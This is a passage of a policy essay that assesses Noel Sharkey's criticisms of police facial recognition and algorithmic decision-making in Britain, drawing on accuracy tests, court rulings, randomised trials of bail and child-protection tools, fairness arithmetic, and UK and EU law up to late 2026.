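Laboratory tests can separate the software's errors from the effects of who is in the crowd. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the Metropolitan Police's live system in 2023. It found no significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6 or above, but more false matches for black people at lower settings. The Met says in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that it never goes below 0.6 and typically uses 0.64. The system's fairness therefore depends on a setting that the police choose, as it did in the dispute between Amazon and the ACLU.

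The laboratory got much worse results for a different tool, which police use to search custody photographs for a face from a recorded image. In tests published in December 2025, the software at a low threshold wrongly returned a match in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people. The rate for black women was 9.9 per cent. Sharkey's claim that facial recognition works best on white men had therefore become doubtful for the Met's live cameras, but it was still broadly true of this tool, which British police used every day. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises to replace it in 2027 with a system that independent testers found accurate and free of bias.

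### Officers and arrests

The police argue that a false alert does little harm because an officer checks it. In the year of the ten false alerts, officers didn't stop four of the people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of the ten.

Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, had a worse experience near London Bridge in February 2024. The software matched him to his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson himself. Holgate and Farbey record that officers correctly doubted they had the right man but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. The stop lasted more than 20 minutes, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*, and the Met later paid him a settlement.

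Live facial recognition did, however, lead to more than 2,100 arrests between the start of 2024 and April 2026. About a quarter were for violence against women and girls. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, scanned more than 470,000 passers-by in six months and led to 173 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people scanned. The suspects included people wanted for rape and kidnap. Cameras at the 2025 Carnival spotted a man whom the courts had wanted for nearly ten years.

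Police would have found some of these people anyway, though probably not the last, after ten years. The claim that the cameras reduce crime is weaker. The Home Office cites a 10.5 per cent fall in crime in Croydon from the year before, but crime can fall for many reasons, and the announcement includes no comparison with similar places without cameras.

Not everyone the software correctly flags is wanted for arrest, either. At the 2026 Carnival, police used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. The other 79 alerts presumably count as successes in the accuracy figures, although those stops ended without an arrest. Checking on sex offenders this way is a different use from finding fugitives. Some people will think it entirely reasonable, but making the cameras more accurate would not settle whether it is justified.

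A total ban would prevent what is now a very small number of false alerts, at least in London, but it would also give up arrests for serious crimes and searches for missing people. That is difficult to defend today on the grounds Sharkey gave in Dublin. A ban on systems that fail an independent test would deal with bias more directly.

### If the software made no mistakes

In 2008, Sharkey warned of police robots that would identify people instantly and look them up in linked databases. Nobody could track a population this way with software that is wrong 19 times out of 20. Every improvement in accuracy since 2018 has therefore made his warning more serious, while weakening the objection that the software makes mistakes.

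Big Brother Watch now mainly makes this argument. It says the Met scanned 4.2 million faces in a year, and that cameras could become "identity checkpoints on every street corner". The police reply that they put up signs and that the system deletes the data of anyone who isn't on the watchlist. If so, the system searches crowds for particular people but keeps no record of where ordinary Londoners go, which falls well short of tracking everybody.

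But only a deletion rule and the length of the watchlist keep it that way, and a later government or police chief could change both without installing new cameras. Until September 2024, the Met's policy allowed the watchlist to include victims of crime and associates of wanted people. The force dropped those categories in a review that followed Thompson's lawsuit, so outside pressure can narrow the rules, though it may also fail to stop them widening.

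The government is paying to triple the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales, and Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) describes plans for permanent cameras on Oxford Street, London's main shopping street, from December. Webster supports lawful police use of the technology but calls it intrusive and in direct conflict with rights to privacy and peaceful assembly. People might stay away from a protest if they expect a camera to identify them, even if the software would not have done so.

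### The law in late 2026

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police facial recognition in Britain, so the courts have had to apply human rights law to policies the police write for themselves. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges, because the force's rules left officers too free to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

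Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, made a similar case against the Met and lost in April 2026. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the Met's September 2024 policy allows live facial recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. Senior officers must authorise each use and consider whether it is proportionate, including whether it might deter people from protesting. The judges thought these limits clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. They also rejected the argument that the technology had become materially more intrusive since the Bridges case.

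The ruling settles less than the Met's celebration implied. Thompson and Carlo argued only that the policy left officers too much discretion. The court therefore did not decide the central objection to mass surveillance, that scanning millions of people is out of proportion to the arrests it produces. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, likewise finds that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The judges also refused to admit a mathematician's evidence on how much of London the policy covers, because it did not help them decide whether the policy was lawful. Big Brother Watch says the hotspots could cover the vast majority of the city, and is raising money for an appeal.

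Parliament may settle the matter first. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced a law that would require police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence, with independent tests for bias and a legally binding code of practice. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies and similar technologies. These rules would constrain police, but how much depends largely on the wording. For example, police could use the cameras when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area", which is nearly always true of central London.

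The measures are due to form part of a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament by 17 November. Webster welcomed them but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced a parliamentary investigation of police technology eight days later. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, had called in February for a pause in the Met's expansion (London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026)). A pause until the bill passes would mean fewer arrests, but it would let Parliament decide on the cameras before Londoners get used to them.

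The European Union chose to legislate first. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a sentence of at least four years.

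A member state must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The Met's practice of scanning a shopping street for everyone on a long watchlist would be very hard to fit within these limits, as would its checks on sex offenders who are not suspected of a new crime.

However, the ban applies only to live use, and police who search recorded footage face looser rules. French police have used 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, according to a report that Crow's Nest picked up in October 2026. It may make little difference to someone in the crowd whether police identify them on the day or later.

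## Algorithms that make decisions about citizens

Sharkey's criticism of facial recognition was part of a wider criticism of decision algorithms. These are programs that decide, or strongly influence, what happens to a person, such as whether they get a job interview, a benefit payment or bail. In December 2019 Sharkey told the Guardian that such algorithms were "infected with biases" and that Britain should stop using all those that affect people's lives.

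FEED's *Fighting AI bias* (2020) quotes the interview at length. Sharkey said there were biases in everything from job interviews to welfare, bail and prison, and called for a moratorium because the algorithms "are not working and have been shown to be biased". He said Google and Microsoft knew about the problem and had looked for a solution for several years without finding one. Until they did, he wanted developers to test each system on hundreds of thousands or even millions of people, as rigorously as drug companies test medicines.

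According to Computing's *AI expert calls for end to use of 'racially biased' algorithms*, Sharkey had always favoured light regulation because he thought rules stifled innovation, but he came to believe that "some innovations are well worth stifling, or at least holding back a bit".

A halt would have affected much of British local government. In a House of Lords debate two months later, a speaker said that about 140 of 408 councils used privately developed risk assessment tools, particularly for benefits (Parallel Parliament, 2020). A moratorium on every algorithm that affects people's lives, if taken literally, would also have stopped the diagnostic software that UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making* credits with earlier and more accurate diagnosis. Sharkey was clearly thinking of employers and public authorities, but a law would have had to specify which algorithms it covered.

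### How old prejudice becomes a neutral score

Sharkey's essay *Algorithmic Injustice*, which the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung published in February 2020, explains how algorithms carry past attitudes into new decisions. Developers train a system on large amounts of past data, which contain the attitudes of the people who produced them. The system finds patterns in the data and applies them to new cases. People then trust the result because they think of computers as neutral.

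Hiring software can discriminate without anyone intending it. Sharkey (2018), in *Responsible RAS*, described software that interviews candidates on their phones, collects 25,000 data points about tone of voice and expression, and scores how similar each candidate is to employees who are already successful. If a company has mostly promoted white men, a good candidate who speaks differently may score badly, even though the software has no rule about race or sex.

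Algorithms can also disadvantage minorities because the data includes too few of them. Sharkey's example is a Google demonstration that trained a system on people's drawings of shoes. Most people drew plain shoes or trainers, so the system classified high heels as "not shoes". More drawings of high heels would probably fix that error, but more records of prejudiced hiring would only reinforce the prejudice in a system trained on them.

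Removing race from the data isn't enough to eliminate bias, because other information can stand in for race. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe gives the example of a postcode that indicates membership of an ethnic community that has historically faced discrimination. The criminologist Pamela Ugwudike calls the belief that removing race solves the problem the "bias elimination fallacy".

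Sharkey also blamed the lack of women and minorities among programmers. In his 2019 Dublin lecture, according to UCD, he said that women made up 20 per cent of workers in Silicon Valley and 11 per cent of those in the UK tech industry. He showed a video of a hotel soap dispenser that worked for a white hand but not a black one. In IBTimes' *Experts warn that Artificial Intelligence robot platforms are 'racist and sexist'*, he says solving the problem will take many more women in the field.

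Hiring a more varied team of programmers is a sensible but partial remedy. Such a team might well have tested the dispenser on a wider range of hands. But it would not remove old prejudices from a company's promotion records, and Sharkey himself writes in his essay that data is the more common cause of unjust decisions.

### Sending officers back to the same streets

Predictive policing tools forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. Their data often come from the police, so officers' past choices can influence the forecast.

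Suppose the north and south of a city have equal amounts of drug dealing, but 60 of the force's 100 officers patrol the north and 40 the south. If each officer makes one drug arrest a month, the force will record 60 arrests in the north and 40 in the south. A tool that assigns officers in proportion to arrests will keep sending 60 north. If it instead concentrates officers in the area with more arrests and sends 80 north, the next month there will be 80 arrests in the north and 20 in the south. The forecast will seem accurate because the number of arrests in each area depends on how many officers patrol it.

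In 2016 the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, an American research organisation, reconstructed one such program and ran it on drug offences recorded in Oakland, California. The program directed police to areas that already had the most recorded offences, although surveys suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. Victims usually report burglary and car theft themselves, so a tool that uses only those reports is less affected by where officers patrol.

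*Automated Racism* (Amnesty International, 2025) found that at least 33 police forces in Britain, almost three-quarters of the total, had used such tools, and argued that the tools were built on discriminatory data. Such wide use makes the concern more urgent, but doesn't show how much each tool changes where officers go or whom they stop. To find that out, someone would have to compare similar areas with and without the tool, which is close to what Sharkey proposed.

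### Testing algorithms like drugs

In a drug trial, researchers randomly assign people to get either the drug or a placebo or the usual treatment, then compare the groups on an outcome they chose in advance. Sharkey specified how many people a trial of an algorithm should include and the result it should reach, "no major inbuilt bias". He did not say what the algorithm should be compared with or how to measure bias.

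Developers can easily test a tool on a million old records, but those records don't show whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released, or what officials will do with the tool's advice. A randomised trial, in which officials use the tool in some cases and not in others, can measure its effect on people's lives.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial of this kind with American social workers who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the workers could consult or ignore a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Children in these families had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. When they had the score, workers also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, whom they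 had previously investigated at unusually high rates, without a detectable increase in harm.

The trial had a sample of 4,681, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands Sharkey called for. That was enough to find a large effect on injuries, but only about 4 per cent of the children were Black, and Grimon and Mills advise more caution about the findings for Black children.

A trial needs many more people to detect a small bias against a small minority. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 20 per cent of the majority and 25 per cent of a minority that makes up 4 per cent of the population. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a trial needs about 15,000 people who should not be flagged. If the tool wrongly flags 21 per cent of the minority instead, the trial needs about 340,000. Most drug trials are far smaller than Sharkey's figure, but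 he was right that detecting subtle bias may take a trial that large.

However, even a perfect trial can't settle what counts as bias. Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people, and half of group A and 30 per cent of group B go on to reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 60 per cent of those who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
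|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 17% |

Among people who will not reoffend, the tool is more than twice as likely to flag those in group A as those in group B. Its developer can still call it fair because a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

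This follows from the arithmetic and not from a fault in the tool. If a share *p* of a group reoffends, the tool catches a share *c* of them, and a share *r* of its flags are right, then it wrongly flags this share of the people who do not reoffend:

*c* × (1 − *r*)/*r* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *c* and *r* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged must differ too, unless every flag is right or the tool catches nobody. The developer could reduce that share to 17 per cent in group A while still catching 300 reoffenders, but then about 78 per cent of flags would be right in group A and 60 per cent in group B, so a flag would be more reliable in group A.

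American courts use a commercial risk score called COMPAS. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) finds no racial disparity in short-term reoffending among defendants in the same COMPAS risk group. This suggests that a given score means much the same for black and white defendants in the short term, but it doesn't resolve complaints about how many people the score wrongly marks as dangerous.

Legislators would therefore have to define "major bias" and decide how to measure reoffending before anyone could run Sharkey's trial. Courts and researchers often use new arrests, but if police watch group A more closely, part of the gap between 50 and 30 per cent may come from the policing.

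### Comparison with human judges

Stopping an algorithm returns the decision to people, who are also biased and inconsistent. According to Mullainathan, different judges treat similar defendants very differently, and the same judge's decisions vary from day to day. Courthouse News reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 per cent of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes about the risk that defendants pose. An official British review concluded in 2020 that algorithmic bias could not be separated from biased decision-making in general, and that good use of data could reveal where human decisions were unfair.

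The best-known evidence that an algorithm could do better than judges comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained software on past New York bail cases to predict what defendants would do if released. Because the data didn't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, they relied on the fact that courts assigned cases to judges almost at random and some judges released more people than others.

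The software started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, and picked the riskiest to jail until it reached the stricter judges' jailing rate. Because all of these defendants had been free, the researchers could count the crimes that jailing them would have prevented. In one simulation, the software could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. It could do either while also reducing racial disparities.

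This is a serious objection to a moratorium, since every year of delay could leave thousands of people in jail unnecessarily. But the study simulated what would happen if courts followed the software. Real judges can ignore it, and the tools courts use are usually much simpler.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. In nearly 1,900 cases, the judge had to choose between releasing the defendant on a signature and requiring a cash deposit as bail. The judge saw a recommendation based on the scores in about half of these cases.

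The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge chose differently from the tool in 30 per cent of cases without seeing its recommendations, and in about 25 per cent when shown them. The tool would have done worse alone, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have gone on to offend. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial covered only one judge, so others might have used the tool better or worse. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on another randomised trial of the same assessment in Utah.

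Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the wider research and find that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They cite a review of six pretrial tools that found accuracy scores between 0.64 and 0.73. This means that, given one person who offends and one who doesn't, the tools give the offender the higher risk score 64 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

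Sharkey's claim that the algorithms "are not working" is too broad. The child protection tool apparently prevented injuries, while the bail tool in Wisconsin made little difference. A moratorium would have stopped both, whereas trials of each tool can show which ones help. His testing proposal is therefore more useful than the moratorium he wanted alongside it.

### Reasons, appeals and deference

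People may be unable to find out why an algorithm decided against them, even if it is accurate. Sharkey wrote in his essay that training produces a large matrix of numbers, and that nobody had found a general way to use it to explain a particular decision. Sharkey (2018), in *The impact of gender and race bias in AI*, had made the same point about choosing targets for weapons. He added that an unjust civilian decision, unlike a killing, could potentially be reversed.

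This description fits deep learning, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most criminal justice tools are older statistical formulas. They could identify only one advanced machine learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. A defence lawyer can work out a Public Safety Assessment score by hand, but the company behind COMPAS publishes little about how its tool works. Researchers who tried to reconstruct it think the formula is fairly simple. The company's secrecy is commercial, so a government could end it by refusing to buy tools that defendants can't examine.

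In 2016 Eric Loomis appealed against his sentence in Wisconsin because he could not examine the risk tool the court had used. *Algorithms in the Justice System* reports that the state's supreme court ruled against him, finding that this had not denied him due process.

People have a better chance of resisting an algorithm when they can see what it has done. In August 2020, exam authorities in England, Wales and Northern Ireland used an algorithm that took account of schools' past performance to set A-level grades, which decide university places. Elbanna and Engesmo (2020), in *A-level results*, write that nearly 40 per cent of grades were lower than teachers' assessments. Students protested that the algorithm was biased against poorer pupils, and the government dropped it. The students had all received their results at once and could compare them with their teachers' assessments. Someone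 the police stop more often because of a crime forecast may never know an algorithm was involved.

A human decision-maker is a safeguard only if they are willing to disagree with the computer. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, worries that police may surrender their judgement to AI systems, which have no agency of their own. The officers who stopped Shaun Thompson acted on a match they doubted.

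The evidence from courts and social work is more reassuring. The Wisconsin judge often disagreed with the tool, and the social workers did not follow their score mechanically. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites research on judges in Virginia who changed how they sentenced when they got a risk tool but later relied on it less. But judges have experience and a duty to make their own decisions, while a junior official with hundreds of files to clear may find it much easier to accept the computer's output.

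It can be hard to know how much a promise of human review protects people. Britain's scheme for EU citizens applying to stay after Brexit was largely automated, but a person checked every case before a decision, according to a newspaper account in AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). Whether the check protected applicants would have depended on how long officials had for each case and how often they overruled the computer.

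### The law and the moratorium

Britain never adopted the moratorium, and its law has since moved in the opposite direction. Until February 2026, organisations could not, with some exceptions, make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects entirely by computer. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this rule. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

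The safeguards give people the right to get information about the decision, contest it and have a human intervene. The legal publisher Chambers explains that a stronger restriction remains for decisions that use special category data, such as information on health or ethnicity. A postcode isn't normally special category data, so a tool could use postcodes that closely track ethnicity without triggering that restriction.

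The rules also apply only when there is no meaningful human involvement, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes. They therefore do not cover a risk score that a judge or police officer genuinely considers, however strongly it influences the outcome. Many of the tools that worried Sharkey work this way. The data protection regulator published draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026. How strictly the regulator defines "meaningful" will largely determine whether an organisation can avoid the safeguards by having someone approve the computer's decisions without reviewing them.

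The European Union's AI Act is closer to what Sharkey wanted. It classes many systems for hiring, welfare, policing, migration and the courts as high-risk. Their makers must examine training data for bias, keep records and design the systems so people can oversee them. But most makers can assess their own compliance, whereas a drug company must convince a regulator before it can sell a new medicine. Sharkey had complained that companies selling software to the police always said it did well in their own tests.

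These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that use only a profile or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban covers predictions about individuals, so police can still use forecasts that send officers back to the same streets.

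Amnesty International UK wants a complete ban on predictive policing. The civil liberties group Liberty asks for independent tests before police use any AI system, continued monitoring, and a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* also calls for a named person to be accountable for every decision that AI assists, and for anyone affected to be told enough to challenge the decision. The group's proposals would give Britain much of the testing that Sharkey asked for in 2019 without first switching off every algorithm already in use.
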